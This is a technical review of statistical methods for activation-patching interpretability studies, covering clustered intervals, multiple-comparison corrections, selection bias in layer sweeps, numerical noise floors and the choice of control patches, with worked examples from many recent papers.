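The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole templates with replacement, keeping all the pairs from each template it draws. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), which compares conversations between models in five pairings, this method widened the intervals by a factor of about 1.5. With so few groups, the intervals still tend to be too narrow. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports this problem with its own intervals from five datasets, and relies instead on whether the result holds when each dataset is left out in turn. The same check would suit a patching study with five templates. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites simulations by Jackson in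 which corrected standard errors were more accurate than bootstrapping for questions grouped by passage or scenario.

Rare outcomes can also make the standard test and the cluster bootstrap disagree. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has 20 items with 84 completions each. For one effect on harmful answers, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18, because a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, but a cautious reader would call the effect undecided.

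The right level of grouping is not always obvious. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models act on safety facts, resamples matched pairs for its main intervals, then repeats the analysis with 43 template families as the units. If the two analyses give different results, the broader grouping is safer to report, provided it has enough groups.

### Five rhyming couplets with twenty completions each

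Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used the cluster bootstrap in an activation patching study of where a language model holds the rhyme it is about to use. The target prompt is the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", and the model writes the second line. In the source prompt, the first line ends in "fear" instead. Ma and Rui copied the residual stream at one layer from the source run into the target run, at either the last word or the line break after it, and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear".

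Ma and Rui used five word pairs (doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear) and sampled 20 completions per pair, which gave 100 completions at each layer and position. But they treated each pair as one independent observation, and computed the intervals for the layer-by-layer rates from 10,000 resamples of the five pairs. When they compared two patches on the same pairs, they resampled the pairs jointly.

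In 13 of the 14 models, patching the line break had little or no effect on the rhyme, which continued to depend on the last word. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme stopped depending on the last word around layer 30 and depended on the line break instead, with a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33. The table compares the published intervals with two alternatives calculated here from the published figures.

| Model and position | Peak rate | If all 100 completions were independent | Published interval, resampling pairs | Approximate t interval for five pairs |
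|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last word | 0.48 | 0.38–0.58 | 0.25–0.72 | 0.11–0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, last word | 0.54 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.35–0.72 | 0.25–0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, last word | 0.73 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.46–0.97 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, last word | 0.74 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.44–1.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B, line break | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.39–0.87 |

Clustering makes the published intervals 1.6 to 2.9 times as wide as the naive ones, which reflects the evidence from five pairs far more accurately. The intervals in the last column are wider still because they correct for the small number of pairs. The finding about Gemma-3-27B still holds, since its rate at the line break ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across the five pairs, and even the weakest pair showed a clear effect. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with steering vectors built from ten rhyme schemes and 1,000 prompts, and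 the same shift from the last word to the line break appeared around layer 30.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Ma and Rui describe the last-word peaks in Qwen3 as rising smoothly with scale, but the interval for the 4B model covers most of the range from 0 to 1. All the models saw the same pairs, so testing the trend means comparing models pair by pair, and there are only five comparisons. Ma and Rui also estimate that five attention heads account for 90% of the line-break effect, but the interval's upper limit is above 100%, and they attribute its width to the small number of pairs.

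The zeros are also weaker evidence than the reported intervals suggest. At the line break, Gemma-3-4B and 12B never produced the source rhyme, so the cluster bootstrap gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. Elsewhere, Ma and Rui treat the 100 completions as independent and report an upper limit of 4% for patches that had no effect. But if a patch tends to work on all completions of a pair or on none, the relevant count is zero pairs in five, which is compatible with up to 52% of pairs responding. All 13 models were tested on the same five word pairs, so testing more models does not increase the number of pairs. The pairs are also similar in kind, since each consists of near-synonyms that do not rhyme and four of the five are gloomy.

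Spreading the same 100 completions over more pairs would have helped most. Going by the published interval for Gemma-3-27B, 20 pairs with 5 completions each would have reduced the standard error from about 0.09 to 0.06. The margin of error would have halved, from 0.24 to 0.12, because the t multiplier also falls with more pairs. An unlimited number of completions on the original five pairs would have cut the margin only to about 0.20.

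### Tests that fail when pairs share a paraphrase

Different rows of a dataset can also be dependent because they share the same wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies surveys in which a language model plays many shoppers and says whether each would buy a product. To allow for the model's sensitivity to wording, the surveyor shows every shopper the same set of paraphrases. A sign test on how many shoppers prefer product A assumes that each decided independently, but a paraphrase that happens to sound attractive shifts all of their answers in the same direction.

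Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two halves and tested for a difference between them. Both halves describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. In some settings, the sign test found a difference more than 80% of the time. The false positive rate rose with the number of shoppers because the test treated each additional shopper as an independent observation.

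This experiment is more convincing than the accompanying proof. As written, the statistical model gives both products the same shift for each paraphrase, and under the null hypothesis that shift cancels out of the comparison. The shifts don't cancel when the two sides have different paraphrases, as in the sneaker experiment. Patching studies have the same problem when they reuse a few source prompts or control vectors across many target prompts.

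The remedy is to average over shoppers for each paraphrase and apply the sign-flip test to those averages. In the experiments, 20 paraphrases with 5 repetitions gave more power than 5 paraphrases with 20 repetitions for nearly every model. Helm and Priebe also claim that power approaches 100% as the number of shoppers grows, whatever the number of paraphrases. That cannot be right for five or fewer paraphrases, because a sign-flip test on so few averages never reaches the 5% level.

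### Are the prompts a sample or the whole population?

Psycholinguists faced the same problem. Experimenters would show many people the same short list of words, average over the words, and conclude that people process, say, nouns faster than verbs. In 1973, Herbert Clark objected that another list might have given a different result. As Długosz and colleagues summarize his *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, researchers who ignore the differences between individual words or sentences can mistake a quirk of their materials for a fact about language. The field's solution was *mixed-effects models*, which estimate the variation between people and between items at the same time.

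Tal Yarkoni extended the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). He pointed out that researchers generalize over the task, the instructions and the experimenter, as well as the stimuli, even though the experiment holds all of these fixed. In activation patching, the list would include the template, the output measure and the model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the model is a sample too, because interpretability researchers generally want their claims to hold beyond the model they studied. It notes that variation between prompts makes the relevant population even harder to define.

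When a claim covers only a fixed set of prompts, those prompts are the whole population, so there is no error from sampling prompts to estimate. This applies to a report that a patch changed the answer on 40 of 50 listed prompts, or to results on a benchmark that everyone runs in full. If the researcher samples completions, the only remaining uncertainty comes from that sampling. The narrow interval of 0.54–0.72 is therefore right for the claim that patching the line break redirects Ma and Rui's own five couplets about 63% of the time. The claim that Gemma-3-27B handles rhyming couplets this way in general needs the wider intervals.

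The reply is sound, but few papers keep to the narrower claim in their titles and abstracts. The choice of prompts mattered a great deal in a case Nadaf cites. Betley and colleagues discovered that narrow training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. They found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. More samples from the eight questions would have made the 20% estimate more precise but would not have moved it toward 6%.

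Treating prompts as a sample does not solve that problem either, because the formulas assume a random draw and researchers usually pick or write their prompts by hand. A clustered interval for five handpicked templates applies only to templates the same person might have written on another day, not to kinds of prompts that person would never have thought of.

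## What does searching many layers and positions do to the sample needed?

Most patching studies try the patch at many layers, token positions or attention heads and report where it had the largest effect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so patching each head in turn means 144 tests. A sweep over 26 layers at 20 token positions means 520 tests. If no head had any effect, about 7 of the 144 tests would still give a p-value below 0.05. A study that searches therefore needs a stricter significance threshold than one that tests a single patch chosen in advance, so it needs more pairs to detect the same effect.

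### The cost of a Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-positive rate by the number of tests. In a 144-head sweep, a head needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, to count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole sweep, called the *family-wise error rate*, at or below 5%.

In the sample-size formula, the multiplier of 1.96 standard errors rises to 3.58. For 80% power, the sample has to grow by a factor of

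$$\frac{(3.58 + 0.84)^2}{(1.96 + 0.84)^2} = \frac{19.5}{7.85} \approx 2.5$$

With a t-test, searching many layers and positions raises the number of pairs needed from 34 to 85 for a standardized effect of 0.5, and from 10 to 26 for an effect of 1.0. The number of pairs needed grows slowly with the size of the sweep. These results all come from arithmetic. The head counts for the larger models come from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026).

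| Sweep | Tests | Growth in sample | Fewest pairs for a sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, chosen in advance | 1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 26 layers at one position | 26 | 2.0 | 11 |
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Heads in Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 26 layers at 20 positions | 520 | 2.9 | 15 |
| Heads in Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 3.5 | 18 |

The last column matters most for small studies. The smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.00049 with 12 pairs and 0.00024 with 13. With 12 pairs or fewer, no head in GPT-2 small can pass, even if its effect has the same sign on every pair.

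The number of random controls also limits how small a p-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a direction with the effects of deleting 500 random ones, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. That is low enough for its eight main tests. A sweep of 144 heads, Bonferroni-corrected at the 0.05 level, would need at least 2,879 random controls per head.

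Patching heads in larger groups reduces the number of tests. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) patches all 12 heads of a layer together on the task with John and Mary, and finds the effect rises from 16.9% at layer 7 to 29.4% at layer 9. Twelve such tests need only about 1.8 times the sample of a single test, but they identify a layer rather than a head.

Settings that the researcher tried and dropped also count as tests. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) finds that four heads picked out by ablation (switching heads off) are all among the 38 of 192 heads that score highest for copying text. The p-value for this overlap is 0.0013, but it rises to 0.0133 after correcting for a search over three kinds of score and three cutoffs.

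### Why the peak of a sweep is too high

Suppose a patch has no effect at any of 26 layers, and the measured means differ from zero only by independent, normally distributed noise. The largest of the 26 means will average about 2.0 standard errors above zero. If the researcher ignores the sign and picks the mean farthest from zero, its distance from zero will average about 2.3 standard errors. For 144 heads, the largest positive value averages about 2.6 standard errors. With the standard error of 0.52 logits from the ten landmark pairs, a patch with no effect would show a peak of about 1 logit across the 26 layers.

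This bias is smaller when one layer's real effect is much larger than the others', because noise then rarely changes which layer scores highest. It is largest when many layers have similar effects. Ma and Rui's peak rhyme rate of 0.63 at layer 33 may be slightly too high because of this bias. Their interval treats the layer as fixed, so it doesn't correct for it.

Neighboring layers are not independent, however. Each adds to the same residual stream, so a prompt pair with an unusually large effect at layer 12 will probably have one at layer 13 too. If every two layers had the same correlation $r$, the expected peak would be

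$$\sqrt{1-r}\;\times\;2.0\ \text{standard errors}$$

which is 0.9 standard errors at a correlation of 0.8. In a real sweep the correlation fades with distance, so the bias lies somewhere between these cases. Correlation also makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. But it gives false peaks a convincing shape, because several adjacent layers rise together. A smooth hump over five layers can come from a single accident in the choice of pairs.

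Comparing a peak with a typical value produces the same bias. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how far attention heads in four layers shift toward a passage of text. The largest head in layer 39 scored 4.5 times the median head of the other layers, but only 1.16 times their largest head. With the head labels randomly shuffled, the largest head in a randomly chosen layer still scored 3.46 times the median head of the other layers.

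Selection also inflates results elsewhere in language-model research. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, into random halves and picked the best model on one half. The winner scored 1.96 percentage points higher on that half than on the other. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the best of four versions. On new questions, the chosen version kept about as much of its measured advantage as a simple model of the noise predicts.

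### Benjamini–Hochberg: limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher who expects many heads to matter may accept a few false ones in a long list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed for this case:

1. Sort the p-values of all $m$ tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05\,k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below that limit.
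4. Report that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

Over many repeated studies, the average share of false positives among the reported heads stays at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated in a suitable way. For the tenth head in a list of ten, the p-value limit is 0.0035, ten times the Bonferroni limit. Ten pairs can therefore be enough. The smallest possible sign-flip p-value with ten pairs is 0.002, and if six of 144 heads reach it, all six pass, although a single head with that p-value would not.

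The guarantee holds for the average list, not for any particular head in it, and it depends on which tests the researcher groups together. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) applies the procedure across the layers of each model. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies it within each family of tests, but acknowledges that its earlier table of attention heads is not fully corrected.

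With many prompts, the correction procedure may exclude almost no heads. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, which used 200 records, 94 of the 96 heads passed. Correction removes only heads whose effects could be noise, so a researcher who wants to know which heads matter also needs a minimum effect size.

### A permutation test on the largest effect

A permutation test can control the family-wise error rate without assuming that the heads are independent:

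1. Compute the mean effect of each head, or its t statistic, across all prompt pairs.
2. For each pair, draw a plus or minus sign at random and apply it to the effects of all heads on that pair.
3. Recompute the statistic for every head and record the largest.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the heads whose real statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

If the signs are interchangeable when a patch does nothing, the probability of reporting any false head is about 5%. Flipping the signs for all heads together preserves the correlation between heads, so the threshold is lower when their effects vary together. The test needs no new model runs and can work with fewer pairs than Bonferroni, because it does not divide the error rate by the number of heads. With six pairs, a head whose effect is far larger than all the others can reach a p-value of 0.031, whereas Bonferroni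 needs 13 pairs.

Wessel (2026) used this test in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* to find heads in Gemma 2 2B that help the model continue patterns such as ABA. For prompts with ten examples, 29 of the 208 heads passed, using 200 pairs and 5,000 rounds of random signs. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method.

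Wessel's version compares raw means, which makes weak heads hard to detect. The strongest head had a mean effect of 9.02 logits. When the signs of its effects are flipped at random, its mean varies with a standard deviation of at least 9.02/√200, or 0.64 logits, which alone raises the threshold for its group of tests above 1 logit. A head with an effect of half a logit would miss that threshold even if the effect were identical on every pair. Using t statistics instead puts heads with large and small effects on the same scale.

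In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used t statistics in a sweep over the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The model answered survey questions as a member of a demographic group. Robbani replaced the output of all attention heads in one layer, at the word naming the group, with the output the model produced for another group, then measured how far the answers moved toward the second group's real survey answers. For groups defined by race and political ideology, the effect was largest at layer 11, with a t statistic of 3.22 across 12 pairs of groups.

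Robbani had already singled out layer 11 in an analysis that involved no patching. Testing only that layer gives a p-value of 0.0020, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests at preselected layers. If layer 11 had instead been picked for having the strongest result in a 32-layer sweep, the same data would give a corrected p-value of 0.066. That correction accounts for the correlation between layers, but this did not lower the p-value here, since Bonferroni would have given about 0.064.

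A p-value corrected for searching many layers and positions can still be misleading if the sampling unit is wrong. Each pair of groups had 20 questions, and when Robbani treated all 240 results as independent, the corrected p-value for layer 11 was 0.0005. Robbani concludes that a follow-up needs more pairs rather than more questions.

### Finding the site on one set and testing it on another

Neither correction removes the bias in the estimated effect at the peak. To avoid that bias, the researcher can choose the site on a *discovery set* of prompt pairs and measure its effect on a separate *confirmation set*. If the sets are independent, the estimate from the confirmation set has no selection bias and an ordinary test is valid, however informal the search was.

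Robbani also did this when looking for heads whose internal arrangement of demographic groups matches the groups' real differences in opinion. For age and party, the correlation between the best of 1,024 heads and the survey data fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 on data not used to choose the head. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The choice of head was also unstable for race and religion, where no head ranked first in more than 22 of 200 random splits.

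Splitting leaves less data for the estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that this widens the confidence interval and that splitting may still select the wrong winner. It also describes *cross-fitting*, in which the two halves swap roles and the researcher averages the two estimates. In a sweep, the halves may choose different layers. The average then describes the effect of patching at whichever layer has the largest measured effect, rather than the effect of a particular layer.

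Splitting ten pairs evenly leaves five for confirmation, which is too few for a sign-flip test to reach the 5% level. A better plan is to use all ten for discovery and write new pairs for confirmation. Pairs from the same template should stay in the same set, because otherwise the confirmation set will share some of the discovery set's chance patterns.

### A null distribution that repeats the search

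When a researcher builds a set of heads in several steps, a permutation test on the finished set doesn't account for the search that produced it. To account for it, the researcher can repeat the entire search on shuffled data, which produces a *selection-matched null distribution*. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) applied this method to Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads.

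Their prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, and they compared prompts with 150 Bs to prompts with 50. The *count effect* is the resulting change in the model's preference between two answer words. To find the heads responsible, they shortlisted 192, narrowed these to 48 by patching them one at a time, and assembled a set of up to 12. They scored each set on how much of the count effect disappeared without it and how well patching it reproduced the effect.

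For the null distribution, they swapped the labels "high" and "low" within each matched pair of prompts with probability one half. Copies of a pair always swapped together, and the data for selection, evaluation and patching each received separate swaps. They then reran the whole search, including the shortlist, and repeated this 99 times. None of the 99 searches matched the real score of 2.69, so the p-value is

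$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{99 + 1} = 0.01$$

The unadjusted p-value of 0.01 is the lowest that 99 trials can give. The adjusted p-value is also 0.01, because Li and colleagues judged only one of the four letter orders testable. They require at least eight unique pairs for both selection and evaluation. Random order meets this requirement, but the other three orders (all Bs first, all Cs first, and alternating) allow only one sequence for each count, so their batches of 48 or 96 rows contain copies of a single pair.

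The test makes it unlikely that the search produced its score from noise, but does not show that the selected heads matter more than others. The score cannot exceed the count effect, and random swaps shrink that effect toward zero, so almost any set of heads that carries much of the effect would score above this null distribution. A comparison with random heads from the same layers is better evidence that the selected heads matter more. In the original experiment, removing the selected heads eliminated 87% of the count effect for random order, while removing random ones eliminated 7%.

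### When a sweep only proposes sites

Researchers have good reason to leave an exploratory map uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Ruling out a false candidate takes one more experiment, but they may never return to a site they missed. For a standardized effect of 0.5, a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads reduces the power of a 34-pair study from 80% to about 17% (arithmetic).

Zhang and Nanda flagged every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads. This rule does not control an error rate, and with pure noise it would flag six or seven of 144 heads. When they used 500 prompts and replaced the names, every head they flagged belonged to the circuit already known for the task. But they missed two of the three main heads that copy the name to the output, and a stricter threshold would have missed them too.

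An uncorrected map can only identify candidate sites. Before claiming that a site matters, the researcher should fix the site, the output measure and the expected direction, then test it on new pairs against a control patch and report the effect size from those pairs. Confirming five candidates with a Bonferroni correction takes about 50 new pairs for a standardized effect of 0.5, or 250 patched runs plus controls. A fully corrected sweep of 144 heads works out to 12,240 patched runs. The two-stage search still has less than 80% power overall, because a real site must make the shortlist before it can be confirmed.

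Robbani's sweep also identified layer 1 as a candidate, which stood out in the first three combinations of demographic attributes. In three further combinations, the p-values at that layer were 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77, and none was significant after correction. Robbani treats the effect at layer 1 as a hypothesis to test in another model.

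## How should the threshold for "no effect" be set and justified?

With enough prompt pairs, almost every component can pass a significance test. To decide which components matter, a researcher needs a no-effect threshold, the size below which a patch effect counts as no effect. Researchers sometimes use any of three quantities as this threshold, but only the smallest effect of interest can justify calling an effect negligible.

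| Quantity | Where it comes from | What a larger patch effect establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise floor | Repeating a measurement without a real patch | The patch changed the output |
| Spread of control patches | Patches that should not carry the information under test | The change is more than the control disturbance produces |
| Smallest effect of interest | The claim that the study makes | The change is large enough to matter |

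### Measurable, attributable and negligible

If the source and target runs of a landmark pair differ by 7 logits, a patch that moves the output by 0.01 logits covers only 0.14% of that difference. In a high-precision number format, where rounding might change the output by only 0.001 logits, this small effect is clearly real. In a coarser format with a noise floor of 0.25 logits, it would be undetectable. A threshold set at the noise floor would therefore be 250 times higher in the coarser format, even though the model uses the component in the same way. A noise floor can also hide an effect that matters. If the model prefers "Rome" by only 0.2 logits, a shift of 0.25 logits away from "Rome" would change its answer.

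A threshold based on the spread of control patches has a similar problem. In the first experiment of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small Qwen model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons (single coordinates inside a layer) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. A threshold based on those random neurons would be close to zero, so nearly any measurable change would count as an effect.

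In the second experiment, one type of control had a large effect. Yavuz asked three models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Scar. The source prompt asked only for the main character, Simba. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from that run reduced the preference for Scar over Simba by a median of 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, depending on the model. A reduction of 1 leaves the two names equally preferred, and a larger one makes the model prefer Simba. In the control, the values came from a question about an unrelated subject, and the median reduction was still 0.85 to 0.92.

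An effect of 0.8 would lie within the range of those controls, so it couldn't be attributed to information about Simba. But it would be wrong to call it "no effect", because it would remove most of the model's preference.

### Measuring the numerical noise floor

Most researchers run language models in *bfloat16*, a number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. *Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of this size in a model's answer scores. A patch effect combines four logits, those of the two answers in the patched and unpatched runs. Rounding each logit to the nearest step can therefore shift the patch effect by up to 0.25 logits, though the typical error works out to about 0.07. The steps are twice as large for logits between 32 and 64, and half as large for logits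 between 8 and 16.

Rounding inside the model adds to this error. Adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a graphics processor may change the order when the batch size changes. Eltahir and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on 225 questions about novels with batch sizes of 1 and 8. Changing only the batch size shifted the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25, with one shift in ten larger than about 0.63 and a maximum of 1.75. On the 11 questions they repeated with an unchanged setup, the scores were identical.

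These are scores for long prompts, sometimes combined from several parts of a novel, so a patching study with short prompts may have a much lower noise floor. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, found that batch size barely mattered when the processor used the same routines. Running 8 or 256 sequences at once gave the same log-probability for 99.3% of tokens. Changing the order of addition, for example by using different routines or splitting the model across processors, produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence, which cannot be converted into a shift in one logit. The two studies are compatible if batch size matters mainly when it changes the order of addition.

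A patching study can measure its own noise floor with a few extra runs:

1. Repeat some unpatched runs with exactly the same setup. The outputs should be identical. If they differ, something in the setup is random.
2. Repeat them with a different batch size and different prompts in the batch. Record the change in the output measure, including its sign.
3. Patch a run with its own activation, by saving the activation from the target run and writing it back in the same place. The effect should be zero apart from rounding, and a large effect usually points to a bug, such as a patch at the wrong token.
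4. Repeat a few pairs in float32, a more precise format, to see how much of the measured effect comes from bfloat16. Yavuz reran the entire first experiment in float32 because bfloat16 was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons.

The first check is not enough on its own. In the study with novels, it would have given a noise floor of zero, even though changing the batch size shifted some scores by more than a logit. It also helps to run the patched and unpatched prompts in the same batch, as Yavuz did, so that a change of batch size cannot affect only one of them.

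#### What averaging over pairs removes

Rounding errors that vary in sign from pair to pair tend to cancel. If they have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an average of $b$, the typical error in the mean effect over $n$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.3 logits, then with 50 pairs the varying part contributes only 0.04 logits to the error in the mean. It also adds to the measured spread between pairs, so an ordinary confidence interval already includes it.

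The average error $b$ does not shrink as more pairs are added. It can arise when all the patched runs use one setup and all the unpatched runs use another, or when the patching code converts every saved activation to a different format. If $b$ is 0.1 logits, it will still be 0.1 logits after ten thousand pairs, and the confidence interval will not account for it. Rerunning the same pair doesn't help either, because an unchanged setup reproduces the same rounding error.

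Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, warns against treating rounding errors as independent random noise. In 10,000 trials with random matrices, switching between single and batched multiplication never changed which of the 1,024 outputs was largest. A model of independent normal errors predicted a change in 1.36% of bfloat16 trials, so it clearly fits poorly. The evidence that errors in different outputs are correlated is weaker. Yashwanth found that 9% of the estimated covariance was between different outputs for bfloat16, and 47% for float16. By calculation, fully independent normal errors would give about 89% with this many outputs and trials, because the estimated covariances between outputs are never exactly zero.

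The noise floor should therefore depend on whether the claim is about a single pair or the mean effect. For a single pair, it has to allow for the largest discrepancy in the checks. For the mean effect, it should be based on the average signed discrepancy over many pairs.

### The larger of 5% and three times the noise floor

Yavuz combines a share of the total effect and the noise floor in one rule. It applies to *interactions*, which measure whether two neurons together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects:

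$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect of patching the neurons in the braces. An interaction counts only if it is larger than

$$\max(5\% \text{ of the full effect},\; 3 \times \text{noise floor})$$

The full effect is the effect of patching all 12 neurons. To find the noise floor, Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets of neurons per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored computations. The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model.

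If the full effect is 7 logits and the noise floor is 0.25, the two terms are 0.35 and 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75 logits. The next table shows the threshold at different noise floors for the same full effect.

| Noise floor (logits) | Three times the noise floor | Threshold | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 5.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 10.7% |
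| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 21.4% |

The noise floor determines the threshold whenever it exceeds one sixtieth of the full effect, or about 0.12 logits here. With a floor of 0.25 logits, an interaction of 0.5 logits would count as no effect even though it is 7% of the full effect. In float32, where the noise floor is lower, the same interaction would count as an effect.

The rule is a sensible way to avoid reporting noise as an interaction, and the factor of three is suitable because an interaction combines three measured effects whose errors can add up. But falling below the threshold doesn't show that an interaction is negligible. With a floor of 0.25 logits, the threshold is 0.75, but only interactions below 0.35 are small by the 5% standard, so those between 0.35 and 0.75 are unresolved. Yavuz found interactions above the threshold in only 4 to 11 of roughly 700 pairs of neurons per model, and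 acknowledges that smaller ones may exist below the noise floor.

A threshold of three times the noise floor is stricter for an ordinary patch effect than for an interaction, because an ordinary patch effect requires only one measured effect. For a mean over many pairs, it is usually far too strict, since averaging cancels much of the rounding error. In both cases, reporting the 5% threshold and the noise floor separately is clearer. If the noise floor is higher than the 5% threshold, more precise measurements are needed.

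### Choosing control patches

A control patch should disturb the model as much as the real patch does, without carrying the information under test. The common types differ in what they keep the same:

| Control patch | What it keeps the same | Explanation it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Location and size of the change | Any change of this size would have the effect | The model may barely respond to random directions |
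| Activation from an unrelated prompt | Location, with a realistic activation | Any other prompt would have the effect | It may disrupt the answer or share content with the real source |
| Random components | Type of patch | Any similar group of components would have the effect | Random components may hardly differ between the two prompts |

A random control of "equal length" can match either the length of the source activation or the length of the change the patch makes. Suppose the source and target activations both have length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Replacing the target activation with the source changes the state by a vector of length about 45, while replacing it with a random vector of length 100 usually changes the state by about 141. The random replacement can therefore disrupt the model more than the real patch simply because it is a larger change. A fairer control adds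 a random vector of length 45 to the target activation.

Random components had the opposite problem in the experiment with capital cities, where they were too weak a control. Yavuz matched the random neurons to the selected ones by layer, and the random neurons had almost no effect. The more informative control replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. This also barely changed the answer, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Zeroing the selected neurons removed a constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

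For the question about Scar and Simba, the real source came from a one-step question and the unrelated source from a two-step question about another subject, so the control changed both the subject and the type of question. A one-step question about another subject would have isolated the effect of the subject. The best controls depend on the claim, but a study that claims to have transferred specific information needs at least one control with a realistic activation from another prompt.

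#### How many controls are enough?

With $K$ random controls or $K$ searches on shuffled data, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 of either. To test a claim about the mean effect over prompt pairs, the researcher can apply the same 19 random vectors to every pair, average each vector's effect over the pairs, and compare those 19 averages with the real patch's average.

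Yavuz drew one random group of neurons per question and lists this as a limitation. In the Qwen model, patching the selected neurons flipped the answer on 10 of 11 questions, and patching random neurons flipped none. That is strong evidence that the selected neurons do more than a typical random group. But zero flips in 11 random groups is compatible with up to 28% of such groups flipping the answer, so we learn little about how unusual the selected neurons are.

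Comparing components with random alternatives is an established method. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues developed formal tests of whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behavior, localizes it and contains no unnecessary parts. Some of these tests use randomly drawn circuits for comparison. Of the six published circuits they tested, those deliberately built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

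### A margin of 0.01 on ten queries

A weak threshold and an unequal control can produce an impressive number of passes, as in a study of system prompts, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the activations of 17 models with and without 20 such prompts. For each layer, they computed a similarity score that is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same structure.

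They then tested whether the layers with low similarity affect the output. In each model, they replaced the activations at the five least similar layers with those from a run without the system prompt, and did the same at the five most similar layers as a control. The output measure was the share of lines in the answer that looked like code, averaged over ten programming requests. A model passed if

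$$|\delta_{\text{least similar}}| > |\delta_{\text{most similar}}| + 0.01$$

where $\delta$ is the average change in the share of code lines. Of the 17 models, 16 passed.

A margin of 0.01 is very small for an average over ten requests. If the two sets of layers give the same result on nine requests, a difference of just over 0.1 on the tenth exceeds the margin. One extra line of code in a nine-line answer changes the share by 0.11. An appendix suggests that each request was run under every system prompt. If the average covers all of these runs, the tenth request would need an average difference of just over 0.1 across the prompts.

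The number of models that passed is better evidence than most individual passes. If the two sets of layers were interchangeable, each model would pass at most half the time, and the probability of 16 or more passes in 17 would be about 0.0001. But the models are not independent, since six belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Every model passed in seven of the study's eight families, and under the same assumption the probability of at least seven such families is about 0.035. Both probabilities are calculated from these counts. All the models also answered the same ten requests, so the count cannot show that the result holds for other kinds of request. Three large models passed by a wide margin, with changes above 0.42 for the least similar layers and below 0.03 for the control layers.

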